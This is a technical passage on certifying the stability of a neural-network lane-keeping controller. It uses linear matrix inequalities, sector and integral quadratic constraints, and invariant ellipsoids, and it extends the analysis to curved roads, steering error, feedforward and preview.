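If the first LMI holds, it still holds after $P$ and all the multipliers are scaled by the same positive number. A large enough number also makes the second LMI hold, because a larger $P$ gives a smaller ellipsoid. The first LMI therefore determines whether a certificate exists for a given $\delta$, and the second only limits the ellipsoid's size.

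### Why the car cannot leave the ellipsoid

Suppose first that there is no steering error and that the state is in the ellipsoid at step $k$. By the second LMI, every first-layer input is within $\pm\delta$, so all the sector terms in the first LMI are nonnegative. $V$ must then decrease, so the state is still in the ellipsoid at step $k+1$. By induction, it stays there at every later step.

Induction shows that the state stays in the ellipsoid. The starting state is in the ellipsoid by assumption. If the state at step $k$ is in the ellipsoid, the sectors hold at that step, and they imply that the state at step $k+1$ is in the ellipsoid too. The argument is not circular, because the sectors at step $k$ depend only on the state at step $k$.

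With the steering error included, $V$ may rise for a step or two, so the proof has to use the whole history. Suppose the state was in the ellipsoid at every step from 0 to $K$. Then all the sectors held at all of those steps. Adding up the first LMI over them and dropping the sector terms leaves

$$V_{K+1}-V_0+\lambda_\Delta\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,p_k^2-q_k^2\bigr)\le-\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{K}|\zeta_k|^2,$$

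where $p$ is the saturated command and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that exists because the LMI is strict. Because the IQC is hard, the sum on the left is non-negative at this $K$, so $V_{K+1}\le V_0\le1$ and the state stays inside for one more step. (For the uncertain case, the published proof sums straight to the final time and leaves the induction to the reader.)

Convergence follows from the same inequality. The right side shows that $\varepsilon$ times the sum of all the squared states never exceeds $V_0$, however long the car drives, so the terms of that sum must shrink to zero.

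Pauli and colleagues prove stability without the induction over sectors. They first assume that the bounds hold for all inputs, prove stability under that assumption, and then show that the inputs never leave the range where the bounds do hold. This can be pictured as replacing each tanh with the straight line $\alpha v$ outside its interval, so that the modified network satisfies the bounds everywhere. If a car with the modified network starts in the ellipsoid, it never produces an input at which the two networks differ, so a car with the original network follows the same path.

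Neither argument works for the whole flat-sided region. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* points out that a trajectory can start where the sector bound holds and leave that region before it converges.

Stored states add a complication. They start at zero, so the certified region is the slice $x^\top P_xx\le1$ of the full ellipsoid, where $P_x$ is the four-by-four block of $P$ for the car. Later the stored states are no longer zero, and the car can leave the slice while the full state stays in the full ellipsoid. For example, take one car state and one stored state, with

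$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The certified starting states are those with $|x|\le1$, but $x$ can later reach 1.15. The sectors remain valid there because the second LMI uses the full $P$. The full $P$ also bounds how far the car can swing, since the offset never exceeds $\sqrt{(P^{-1})_{11}}$ metres.

### Solving the LMIs and sweeping the bound

The bound $\delta$ cannot be one of the solver's unknowns, because it determines the slopes $\alpha_i$, which multiply the unknown $\lambda_i$. The procedure fixes it first:

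1. Choose $\delta$, propagate the intervals through the network, and compute the sectors and the command bound.
2. Build both LMIs from the car model, the weights and the sectors.
3. Ask the solver for the solution with the smallest trace of $P_x$, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries.
4. Repeat for other values of $\delta$ and keep the largest ellipsoid.

Pauli and colleagues replace the fixed range of values in step 4 with two searches. They first find the largest feasible $\delta$ by bisection, which is reliable because a solution for one value of $\delta$ can be adjusted to suit any smaller one, where the sectors are narrower. They then look for the best value below that limit with a golden-section search, which compares two trial points and discards about 38% of the interval at each round. Narrowing an interval of length 1.47 to less than 0.01 takes 12 solves. The golden-section search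 assumes that the trace has a single local minimum as $\delta$ varies, so a coarse grid is a sensible check.

The trace is a convenient but crude measure of size. Each diagonal entry of $P_x$ is one over the square of the distance the ellipsoid reaches along that axis, so a small trace means a long reach along all four axes. But the entries have different units. Measuring the heading error in degrees instead of radians would divide its entry by about 3,300, and the solver would give heading almost no weight. It is better to first divide each state by the largest deviation that matters in practice.

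Volume doesn't depend on units in this way, but maximising it is not a convex problem in $P$. A common workaround is to solve once, call the result $P_{\text{old}}$, and then minimise the trace of $P_{\text{old}}^{-1}P_x$. Repeating this step never reduces the volume.

### Solver tolerance and rechecking

Numerical solvers cannot enforce a strict inequality. Yin and colleagues suggest either requiring every eigenvalue of the first LMI's matrix to be at most $-10^{-6}$, or solving with "less than or equal to zero" and checking afterwards whether the constraint is active. Even with these remedies, a solver works with rounded numbers and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance. An eigenvalue that should be negative can therefore come back slightly positive, in which case the result proves nothing.

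It is safest to treat the solver's answer as a candidate and check it separately. The check starts by rounding $P$ and the multipliers to short decimals and treating these as exact. It then recomputes the sectors, rounding every lower slope down and the command bound up, which can only loosen the constraints. Finally, it rebuilds both LMIs with code that shares nothing with the original program.

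The last step is to test the signs without rounding error. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when Gaussian elimination without row swaps produces only positive pivots, and a computer can carry out the elimination in exact fractions. A matrix with 134 rows is small enough for this. (For the first LMI, the test applies to minus the matrix.)

The second LMI often fails this test at first, because the best ellipsoid usually touches the flat sides of its region and even a slight rounding error pushes it through. Multiplying $P$ and all the multipliers by 1.0001 fixes this and shortens the ellipsoid by only 0.005% in each direction.

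The margin of $10^{-6}$ also makes the guaranteed convergence slow. If there is no steering error and the largest eigenvalue of $P$ is 4, the LMI guarantees only that $V$ falls by one part in four million per step. At that rate, $V$ would take 15 hours to halve. The real car presumably returns in seconds, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

Replacing $V(\zeta)$ in the first LMI with $0.98\,V(\zeta)$ guarantees usefully fast convergence, with $V$ halving within about 0.7 seconds. The IQC for the steering error must then hold with later time steps weighted more heavily, so an error that dies away slowly may no longer satisfy it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) defines constraints of this kind.

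### The 2020 vehicle experiment

Yin and colleagues applied the method to their 64-neuron lane-keeping policy on a straight road, with the 30-degree steering limit and a steering error gain of at most 0.1. They solved the problem twice at $\delta=0.6$, first with local sectors alone and then with the off-by-one constraint added. They also looked for the largest $\delta$ at which each version had a solution.

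| | Local sectors | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $P_x$ | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| $\det(P_x^{-1})$ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Volume, relative to the first column | 1 | 1.85 |
| Largest feasible $\delta$ | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The second region has 1.85 times the volume of the first, because volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant. Spread evenly over four dimensions, that is growth of about 17% in each direction. The paper incorrectly describes the determinant as proportional to the volume, which would make the second region 3.4 times as large as the first.

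No diagonal entry of $P_x$ can exceed the trace, so the ellipsoid extends at least $1/\sqrt{\text{trace}}$ along every axis. With the off-by-one constraint, a car running parallel to its lane is therefore guaranteed, in the model, to return to the line from up to 0.58 m away. With sectors alone, the distance is 0.47 m. The ellipsoid extends farther than these figures because the other three diagonal entries make up part of the trace.

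The same calculation for heading shows that the region reaches at least 0.58 radians, or 33 degrees, with no sideways drift and no rotation. In that state the car travels along the lane while pointing 33 degrees away from it, so its rear tyres have a slip angle of 33 degrees. Even on dry asphalt, the linear tyre model predicts more force than the rear tyres can provide once the slip angle exceeds 3.3 degrees. Part of the certified region is therefore valid for the equations but does not apply to a real car.

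Adding one more matrix to the second LMI would remove those states from the region. The rear slip angle, $e_\theta-(\dot e-b\,\dot e_\theta)/U$, is a linear function of the state, so an analyst can bound it the same way as a neuron's input. A bound of 3.3 degrees would shrink the region along the heading axis by at least a factor of ten. The front slip angle also depends on the steering command, so bounding it requires a bound on the command as well.

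### Later results for the same policy

In 2021 Pauli and colleagues used the same trained network, steering limit and uncertainty, and tuned $\delta$ for each set of constraints. In the third set, they compare each neuron with itself one time step earlier and later.

| Constraints on tanh | Smallest trace | Largest feasible $\delta$ | Unknowns | Time per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
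| Off-by-one added | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| Both time directions | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

The first two traces are 13% and 6% below the 2020 values. Tuning $\delta$ probably explains most of the reduction, but perhaps not all of it. The numbers of unknowns are consistent with Lyapunov matrices for 7, 71 and 135 states, which suggests that the saturation and the steering error had three stored states of their own and were described in somewhat more detail.

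The rerun is also a partial check of the original result. It reproduced the limit of 0.67 exactly with different modelling software, but both groups used the same solver, MOSEK.

The first stored value per neuron is clearly worth having. The second reduces the trace by another 1% and multiplies the solving time by 17. The search over $\delta$ requires 12 solves, which take about 25 minutes on a laptop with the off-by-one version and about seven hours with the last version.

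The bounds cause some of the remaining conservatism, and their effect could be large. On a two-state system, *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* reports that testing the true rate of change of $V$, instead of a bound on it, gives a larger region than the method of Yin and colleagues. This takes 5.45 seconds, compared with 1.03 for their method. However, the test covers only sampled points on the ellipse's boundary, so the larger region is a good estimate that is not yet proven. Proving it would require a bound on what happens between the samples.

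### Larger networks and uncertain cars

The computation scales fairly well with sector constraints alone. Wang and colleagues solved a full LMI of this general type for 60 layers of 50 neurons on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but ran out of memory at 80 layers. Stored states require much more computation. A network with 512 tanh units and one stored value per unit would need a Lyapunov matrix with more than 130,000 free entries.

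For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues split the LMI into a part for the controlled system and a part for the network, linked by a few shared matrices. They work through the network one layer at a time, so the size of the remaining LMIs depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The results are upper limits on how strongly the loop amplifies the difference between two disturbances (lower is better). In a simulated spacecraft docking, with a network of two 256-unit tanh layers and thrust uncertain by 5%, the limit was 1.15 with the full LMI, 1.23 with the split version, and 1.79 when the whole network was summarised by a single gain. The split version also handled 5,000 layers, with a faster but looser treatment of the network.

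This method would fail for the lane-keeping policy as it stands. It bounds the slope of tanh globally between 0 and 1, so its guarantee must hold even if the network outputs zero. The spacecraft would remain stable in that case, because its network only adds a correction to a linear controller that already stabilises it. The car has no such controller, but a designer could use the method by training the network as a correction to a conventional lane-keeping controller.

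A different extension allows for uncertainty in the car's mass, speed and tyre stiffness, which the 2020 analysis holds fixed. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu (2025) let every entry of $A$ and $B$ lie anywhere in a known interval. They rewrite the original LMI, which contains the product $A^\top PA$, using a larger matrix in which $A$ and $B$ appear only linearly. If that matrix is negative definite at every corner of the box of possible entries, it is negative definite throughout the box, because every point in the box is a weighted average of the corners.

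The difficulty is the number of corners, which can reach $2^{20}$, about a million, with four states and one input. For the car, the first column of $A$ is known exactly, which leaves at most 65,536. Zhang and Xu also give three conditions that avoid the corners and need less computation. Either all three conditions hold or none does, and they can miss certificates that the corner test would find. The intervals add further conservatism, because a change in mass alters many entries together and the box includes combinations of entries that no car has.

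### When the solver finds no certificate

If the LMIs are infeasible, no single quadratic function decreases under every behavior the bounds allow, but the policy may still be stable. For the lane-keeping policy at $\delta=0.8$, the LMIs are infeasible with sector constraints alone but become feasible when the off-by-one constraint is added, even though the policy is unchanged.

If the LMIs have no solution, the analyst can first check whether the sectors are too wide by reducing $\delta$ to 0.01. At that value, the lower slope in the first layer is 0.99997 and the policy is practically the linear controller $u=W^3W^2W^1x$. If the LMIs then have a solution, the sectors were too wide. The analyst can raise $\delta$ in small steps to find the largest value at which the LMIs remain solvable, or add the off-by-one constraint.

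If the LMIs still have no solution at that value, the next step is to remove the steering error. If they then have a solution, the uncertainty bound was too large. This conclusion is more reliable than the first one, because the test is exact for a linear controller with a single uncertain block and no saturation, so a failure means that some steering mechanism within the bound destabilises the car. Lowering the bound from 0.1 until a solution appears shows how much error the policy can tolerate near the lane centre.

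If the LMIs fail even without the steering error, computing the eigenvalues of $A+BW^3W^2W^1$ helps locate the fault. If any has magnitude greater than 1, the policy itself is unstable near the lane centre and needs retraining. If all have magnitude less than 1, the linear loop is stable and a quadratic Lyapunov function for it must exist, so the fault is in the computation, perhaps a sign error in the car model or badly scaled units.

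The meaning of a failed search also depends on the method. For a fixed $\delta$ the LMIs are a convex problem, so a solver can often show that no solution exists. The split method of Wang and colleagues adjusts some unknowns while holding others fixed, so it can miss a solution that exists. Their program therefore returns "unknown" when it fails. Showing that a policy fails away from the lane centre requires other evidence, such as a simulated run that diverges or settles into a repeating cycle.

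## Extending the certificate to curved roads

The certificate for the 64-neuron policy covers only straight roads, although Yin and colleagues trained the policy on curvatures between −1/200 and 1/200 per metre. Training on bends does not extend the certificate to them, and the training may have included few sustained bends. Each curvature was drawn at random and lasted one time step, or 0.56 m of road. If the draws were uniform and independent, the average curvature over one second was typically around 1/2,450 per metre, which is nearly straight. A long bend of 200 m radius, which requires the wheels to stay turned for several seconds, would practically never have occurred.

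The mix of bends in training seems to matter. The network in *NeuroDOB* learned on a road with frequent, sharp changes of curvature. On a second road, where curvature stayed within a narrower range, it could not fully reproduce the driving it had learned to match, which the paper attributes to the difference in curvature.

### Steady cornering

On a bend of constant radius the car can settle into a steady state. Setting all the rates and accelerations in the lateral error model to zero leaves two equations:

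$$136.2\,e_\theta+73.8\,u=751\,c,\qquad -26.3\,e_\theta+58.1\,u=201\,c .$$

Their solution is $e_\theta=2.92c$ and $u=4.78c$. At a radius of 200 m, the heading error is 0.0146 radians (0.84 degrees, with the nose pointing into the bend) and the front-wheel angle is 0.0239 radians (1.37 degrees). The lateral acceleration is $U^2c=3.92$ m/s², or 0.4 times gravity.

Geometry alone would require 0.77 degrees of steering, the wheelbase times the curvature. The other 0.60 degrees is the difference between the slip angles that the front and rear tyres need to hold the car in the bend, which are 1.92 and 1.32 degrees. On dry asphalt, both are well below the 4.8 and 3.3 degrees at which the linear tyre model reaches the force limit. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the bend uses 80% of the available grip, and the linear model is doubtful.

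The policy determines the offset, which is missing from both equations, again because of the zero column in the model. A policy that does not take the curvature as an input has to produce 1.37 degrees of steering from the lane errors alone, so the car must drift outwards until the errors are large enough to produce that angle.

With the two-neuron network from the earlier example, the car settles 27 cm towards the outside of the bend. For small errors, the network behaves like the linear controller $u=-0.149e-1.11e_\theta$, which happens to stabilise the lateral error model. This controller treats the car's inward-pointing nose as a heading error and steers against it. The lateral offset must also compensate for that steering, which accounts for 11 cm of the 27 cm. The offset is roughly proportional to curvature, so it is about 5 cm on a 1,000 m bend.

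### Recentring the certificate

For a constant curvature, the steady state $x_*$ satisfies the same equation as the moving car. Subtracting one from the other removes the curvature:

$$x^+-x_*=A(x-x_*)+B(u-u_*).$$

The LMIs keep their form, with offset local sectors around the steady tanh inputs, and the certified region becomes an ellipsoid centred on $x_*$. Yin and colleagues' theorem for a car without steering error already allows a non-zero equilibrium.

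Recentring widens the sectors only slightly here. In the two-neuron network, the first tanh input settles at about −0.05. With $\delta=0.6$ on either side of that point, the lower slope of its sector falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The saturation sector also widens, because the steady command takes up 1.37 of the 30 degrees available on one side. With a command bound of 35.6 degrees, its lower slope falls from 0.843 to 0.836.

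This gives a certificate for one curvature, and a road has infinitely many. In their work on setpoint tracking, Pauli and colleagues find a single certificate for a whole range of constant targets, and the same algebra works for a range of constant curvatures. Their loop includes an integrator, an extra state that accumulates the tracking error and feeds it into the command until the error is gone. For the car, the steady offset is then zero and the steady heading error is $2.92c$, so $x_*$ is linear in $c$. The solver looks for $P$ and a positive number $Q$ that certify every pair of state and curvature with

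$$(x-x_*(c))^\top P\,(x-x_*(c))+Qc^2\le1,$$

where $x$ now includes the integrator. The sharper the bend, the smaller the region of starting states. In their pendulum example, with ten tanh units, one solve of half a second covered every target angle from −0.2 to 0.2 radians.

A shared certificate needs looser sectors because the bounding lines must be allowed to cross anywhere in the interval. The safe lower slope is therefore the smallest derivative of tanh over the interval, which is 0.71 at $\delta=0.6$, compared with 0.90 for the sector around zero.

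Pauli and colleagues enlarge their region further with a reference governor, a program that replaces an unreachable target with the nearest reachable one. This does not help on a road, since the car cannot choose a gentler bend. The integrator is useful there, and other designs achieve the same result in other ways. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) models the curvature term as an integrating disturbance and reports near-zero steady-state errors on tight curves.

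### How steering error moves the equilibrium

The theorem that covers uncertain steering does not extend to bends in the same way. It assumes that the equilibrium is at the origin for every permitted error block $\Delta$. This is true on a straight road, where a zero command produces zero error. On a bend the wheels must turn by 1.37 degrees, but the mechanism may oversteer or understeer by up to 10%, so the command needed to produce that angle can be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.52 degrees. With the two-neuron network, the car therefore settles between 25 and 29 cm from the line, depending on the error. A Lyapunov function centred on any one of these equilibria is not zero at the others.

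The IQC also fails when signals are measured as deviations from the steady state. Suppose the error is a tenth of a lagged copy of the command, and the policy gives the right steady command from the first step. The error starts at zero and rises gradually to its steady value $q_*$. Initially, the command's deviation is zero and the error's deviation is $-q_*$, so the first term of the sum is $-q_*^2$. The sum therefore starts negative, as it did when the steering mechanism was not at rest at switch-on. The constant multiplier also admits mechanisms whose gain keeps changing, for which no equilibrium exists.

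One way around this is to prove that any two trajectories approach each other, without specifying the point they converge to. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* takes this approach for uncertain parameters. A metric that proves convergence for the nominal system often still works after the uncertainty moves the equilibrium. Those parameters are constants, so an unknown block with memory would need a further argument. The other way is to drop convergence to a point and prove only that the car stays close to the line, which is necessary anyway when the curvature changes.

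### Joining one bend to the next

Proofs that assume constant curvature do not hold where the curvature changes. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) computes an invariant ellipsoid, meaning one the car never leaves, for each curvature on a grid, and checks the values in between. It states that the guarantee does not strictly hold when the curvature jumps, because the steady state jumps too. The guarantee in *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) that the constraints stay satisfiable likewise holds only while the curvature is constant.

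A jump is harmless if the old steady state lies inside the certified region of the new one. For a rough estimate, suppose each recentred certificate for the 64-neuron policy were as large as the straight-road one, whose $P_x$ has a trace of 2.9, and the steady offset were 27 cm. $V$ is at most the trace times the squared length of the state, so a car entering a 200 m bend from a straight would start with $V$ no higher than 0.21. Going directly from a left-hand bend to a right-hand one doubles the distance and quadruples this bound, to 0.84. Both values are below 1, so the car would converge if it had settled before each change, though it may not have time to do so on a winding road.

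### Curvature as a bounded disturbance

To cover every possible road, the proof can treat curvature as a disturbance that may take any value up to a limit $\bar c$ at every step. It then has to show that a car in the ellipsoid $V\le1$ is still there one step later. It is enough that, for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(\zeta^+)\le\gamma\,V(\zeta)+(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{c}{\bar c}\right)^2 .$$

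If $V(\zeta)\le1$ and $|c|\le\bar c$, the right side is a weighted average of two numbers that are at most 1, so $V(\zeta^+)\le1$. *Robust Output Regulation with Ellipsoidal State and Input Constraints* (2026) uses the same weights for a general bounded input.

In the first LMI, this means adding the curvature column of the car model to $x^+$, replacing $-V(\zeta)$ with $-\gamma V(\zeta)$, and subtracting $(1-\gamma)(c/\bar c)^2$. With local sectors alone, the matrix grows from 70 rows to 71. The second LMI changes only if the network receives the curvature as an input, because the curvature then takes up part of each first-layer limit $\delta$. Since $\gamma$ multiplies the unknown $P$, the solver cannot choose it, and the analyst sweeps over $\gamma$ as with $\delta$.

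The offset never exceeds $\sqrt{(P^{-1})_{11}}$, but unlike in the earlier guarantee, the car does not converge to a fixed state while the curvature keeps changing. Once the road straightens, $V$ shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ per step, apart from the effect of the steering error. The ellipsoid must contain the steady states for bends in both directions, so with the two-neuron network and $\bar c=1/200$ it must extend at least 27 cm to either side.

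### The scalar example with a disturbance

Adding a disturbance to the scalar loop from the earlier sections gives

$$x^+=1.1x+\operatorname{sat}(-0.5x)+d,\qquad |d|\le0.1,$$

with a steering limit of 0.5. Consider the interval from $-r$ to $r$. If $r$ is at most 1, the command never saturates, and the worst next state is $0.6r+0.1$. This stays within the interval when $r\ge0.25$. Beyond 1 the correction is stuck at 0.5, the worst next state is $1.1r-0.4$, and the interval holds when $r\le4$. Every half-width from 0.25 to 4 is therefore invariant.

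A state that starts anywhere inside 4 moves down towards 0.25, so 4 measures how far away the loop can start and 0.25 measures how closely it eventually tracks. Without the disturbance, these numbers were 5 and 0. Just beyond 4, a constant push drives the state outward, from 4.1 to 4.11 and then further. If the steering can also be up to 10% too strong or too weak at each step, the range shrinks to between 0.29 and 3.5.

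The inequality with $\gamma$ gives exactly the same limits, but only with $\gamma=0.6$ for the smallest interval and $\gamma=0.975$ for the largest. A single value picked in advance would not give both limits.

### Exponentially weighted constraints

The last calculation was easy because the steering error stayed within its 10% limit at every step. The hard IQC for the steering block limits only a running sum, so the straight-road proof summed the inequality over all steps.

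With a persistent disturbance, a plain sum fails because the curvature terms pile up without limit. Old steps have to count for less. Multiplying the inequality for step $k$ by $\gamma^{K-k}$ before adding gives

$$V_{K+1}\le\gamma^{K+1}V_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma^{K-k}\left(\frac{c_k}{\bar c}\right)^2-\lambda_\Delta\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma^{K-k}\bigl(0.01\,p_k^2-q_k^2\bigr).$$

The first two terms together never exceed 1, since the weights form a geometric series. But the last sum is now weighted too, and it can be negative even when the unweighted sum is not. With the mechanism that echoes a tenth of the previous command, a single 10-degree command gave terms of 1 and −1, which cancel when unweighted but add up to $0.98-1=-0.02$ with $\gamma=0.98$.

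The proof therefore needs an exponentially weighted IQC, one whose weighted sum is non-negative at every $K$. The literature calls it $\rho$-hard. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints*, combine such constraints with outside disturbances and non-zero starting states. (Their $\rho^2$ is the $\gamma$ used here, while in their 2022 paper $\rho$ itself is $\gamma$.)

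For a linear time-invariant block, the weighted constraint still bounds the gain, but the analyst measures that gain on the circle of radius $\sqrt\gamma$ in the complex plane instead of the unit circle, which penalises long memory. All the mechanisms below have a gain of 0.1 on the unit circle.

| Steering error | Weighted gain at $\gamma=0.98$ |
|---|---|
| Constant 10% error | 0.100 |
| Echo after one step | 0.101 |
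| Tenth of a copy lagged by 0.1 s | 0.106 |
| Echo after one second | 0.166 |
| Tenth of a copy lagged by 2 s | no finite bound |

So assuming a gain limit of 0.1 is no longer enough, and the analyst also has to specify how quickly the effect of past inputs on the steering mechanism fades. For a real mechanism that settles within a few tenths of a second, raising the bound slightly would be enough. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes the weighting milder, but the LMI then allows $V$ to decay more slowly and the curvature's effects to build up for longer.

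The sectors of tanh and saturation hold at every step, so they survive any weighting. The off-by-one constraint needs one change, which is to multiply the stored value by $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma^{K-k}(w_k-mv_k)\bigl[(v_k-w_k)-\gamma(v_{k-1}-w_{k-1})\bigr]\ge0 .$$

The earlier area argument still applies. Each term is at least $F(g_k)-\gamma F(g_{k-1})$, and the weighted sum of these lower bounds reduces to the final area, which is never negative.

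An analyst could avoid this issue by using only constraints that hold at every step, but the resulting bounds can be looser than necessary. *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) bounds the states that a system with an unknown constant parameter can reach under persistent disturbances. Its weighted constraints gave a bounding ellipsoid with about half the volume of the one an earlier method found with stepwise constraints. The method also lets the weighted sum fall below zero by an amount that depends on the final state of the constraint's filter, which makes more constraints usable.

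### What an energy gain does not bound

A more traditional way to describe the effect of curvature is an energy gain $g$ from curvature to offset. Adding $e^2-g^2c^2$ to the first LMI of the undisturbed problem and summing over time gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}e_k^2\le V_0+g^2\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k^2 .$$

All steps have equal weight, so the ordinary hard IQC is enough, and the solver can find the smallest $g$ directly. Over a long drive, the root-mean-square offset is at most $g$ times the root-mean-square curvature.

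However, a bound on an average does little to show that the car stays in its lane at every moment. At any given moment, the same inequality guarantees only that $V$ is at most $V_0$ plus $g^2$ times the total energy of the curvature so far. *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems* (2024) has a lemma of this form, in which the size of the ellipsoid depends on a bound on the disturbance's total energy. A 20-second bend raises the bound on $V$ by twice as much as a 10-second bend of the same curvature, even if the car settles after three seconds.

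In the scalar loop, the energy gain near zero is 2.5, which correctly gives an average deviation of 0.25 under a constant push of 0.1. But the bound on the peak after $K$ steps from zero is $x^2\le0.025K$, which reaches 1 after 40 steps, even though the real state never exceeds 0.25. Steering starts to saturate at 1, so the guarantee based on unsaturated steering no longer applies. A quadratic function chosen only to limit the peak extends the guarantee to 64 steps. A neural policy adds a second limit, because its local sectors are valid only while $V\le1$. An energy gain can therefore certify a short bend followed by a straight, but not a long series of bends.

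### Feedforward

If the car knows the curvature, it can supply the steady steering angle itself and leave only the corrections to the policy:

$$u=4.78\,c+\pi\bigl(x-x_{\text{ref}}(c)\bigr),\qquad x_{\text{ref}}(c)=(0,\,0,\,2.92c,\,0).$$

With this feedforward, the policy receives zero error on a constant bend and the car stays on its line. Every tanh input is then zero at equilibrium, whatever the curvature, so the 64 sectors used for the straight road carry over unchanged and only the saturation sector has to shift.

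Feedforward does not cancel the bend at every instant. Steering produces sideways and angular acceleration in the ratio 73.8 to 58.1 and curvature in the ratio 751 to 201, so no single wheel angle can cancel both. For the deviation $z=x-x_{\text{ref}}(c)$, without saturation or steering error, the model gives

$$z^+=Az+B\,\pi(z)-\bigl(x_{\text{ref}}(c^+)-x_{\text{ref}}(c)\bigr).$$

Only the change in curvature remains, and it is usually small because roads are built to lead into bends gradually. If the curvature builds up to 1/200 over 60 m, the heading target moves by 0.008 degrees per step, compared with a single jump of 0.84 degrees if the bend starts abruptly. The invariant-ellipsoid condition applies as before, with the change in curvature as the disturbance.

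Vu and colleagues drop curvature from the model, either assuming that feedforward compensates for it or treating it as a known command. Their certificate therefore does not cover curvature transitions or measurement errors.

Those errors can be considerable. If the car misjudges the curvature by 10%, feedback has to correct for the remaining tenth, which leaves an offset of 2.7 cm with the two-neuron network. About 44% of the steady wheel angle depends on tyre stiffness and the square of the speed. At 30 m/s the 200 m bend needs a wheel angle of 1.46 degrees, so feedforward tuned for 28 m/s falls 0.09 degrees short. If the map places the start of an abrupt bend 5 m too late, feedforward misses the full curvature for nine steps. In the proof, the error in the measured curvature is a disturbance with its own bound, alongside the change in curvature.

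Feedforward also uses up steering range. The 1.37 degrees needed for this bend hardly matters when the limit is 30 degrees, but *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) suggests a limit of two or three degrees at highway speeds. The car will drift outwards on the bend, and a 2-degree limit leaves only 0.63 degrees for correcting that.

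### Preview

Cameras and maps can also show the curvature ahead of the car, so it can start steering before a bend. To measure how much this helps, researchers compute controlled invariant sets. Such a set contains the states from which steering can keep the car within its limits forever on every permitted road.

*Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (2023) does this for a car at 30 m/s that must stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre. Most of the benefit comes from the first seven steps of preview. (The paper calls its disturbance road curvature and limits it to 0.05, but as a curvature that would be a 20 m radius, which no car can follow at that speed. It appears to be a yaw rate, in which case the radius is 600 m.)

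Preview matters more when the steering is slow. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) models a car whose steering responds ten steps late. The controlled invariant set is nonempty with eight steps of preview. With fewer, it is empty, so no controller, neural or otherwise, can guarantee to keep that car within its limits on every permitted road.

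To include preview in the certificate for a neural policy, the analyst adds the upcoming curvature values to the state. At each step, these values move forward by one place, and a new value enters at the far end as the disturbance. Eight steps of preview would add eight states, far fewer than the 64 that the off-by-one constraint stores.

### Lane-keeping proofs that include curvature

The closest published result for a neural policy is by Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*. Their controller is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from step to step, and it learned from a predictive controller that knew the upcoming speed changes. The proof allows for uncertain speed and treats the road's curvature as an outside input $\varphi$. It bounds the Lyapunov function by a number that the car can update as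 it drives:

$$S^+=\gamma S+\eta_1\lVert\varphi\rVert^2+\eta_2\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

where $S$ starts at the initial value of $V$, $d$ is any other disturbance, and the solver supplies the weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The bound on the offset then widens in bends and tightens again on straights. All the constraints hold at every step, so the problem with summed IQCs never arises, but neither does the proof cover a steering mechanism with memory.

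The vehicle model assumes that the tyres do not slip, so for the car in this example it would predict 0.77 degrees of steering in the 200 m bend instead of 1.37. The stability condition also cannot hold exactly as printed. It requires $V$ not to rise even when curvature pushes a car with zero error off the line, and it lists as positive definite some multipliers that have to be indefinite. The approach makes sense if the stability test sets the curvature to zero and only the later bound includes it.

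Most other proofs that account for curvature concern correct-by-construction controllers, which the designer derives from the safety requirement instead of checking afterwards. Xu and colleagues treat the yaw rate that the road demands, speed divided by radius, as a time-varying disturbance. They use sum-of-squares programming to find a control barrier function, whose sign shows whether a state is in a safe set. At each moment, a small optimisation program picks the steering command closest to the existing controller's request that keeps the vehicle in that set. The existing controller can be a black box, so it could be a neural network. The guarantee then comes from the program that overrides the network, and does not indicate how often overrides are needed. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) supervises a linear lane-keeping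 controller in a similar way, using a set that accounts for bends measured in advance.

*Robust Tracking of Curvature-Constrained Paths for Uncertain Dubins Systems* (2026) proves that the tracking errors stay in a fixed set on any path of limited curvature, and that they converge to zero despite bounded disturbances. It uses a sliding-mode controller, which switches its command sharply according to the sign of a combined error. The proof depends on the controller's specific formula, so it does not transfer to a trained network. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) considers a vehicle in a lane, but its neural network models the vehicle rather than the controller, and the road is straight.

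Controlled invariant sets can also help to find roads on which a policy fails. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) starts the car at the boundary of such a set and constructs curvature profiles that push it outwards. The tests found failures in three conventional controllers, of which the predictive controller performed best and the purely proportional one worst. The same procedure would work for a neural policy. Some steering command could keep the car safe from each starting state, so any failure would be due to the policy.

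## Training a policy that can be certified, and rechecking it

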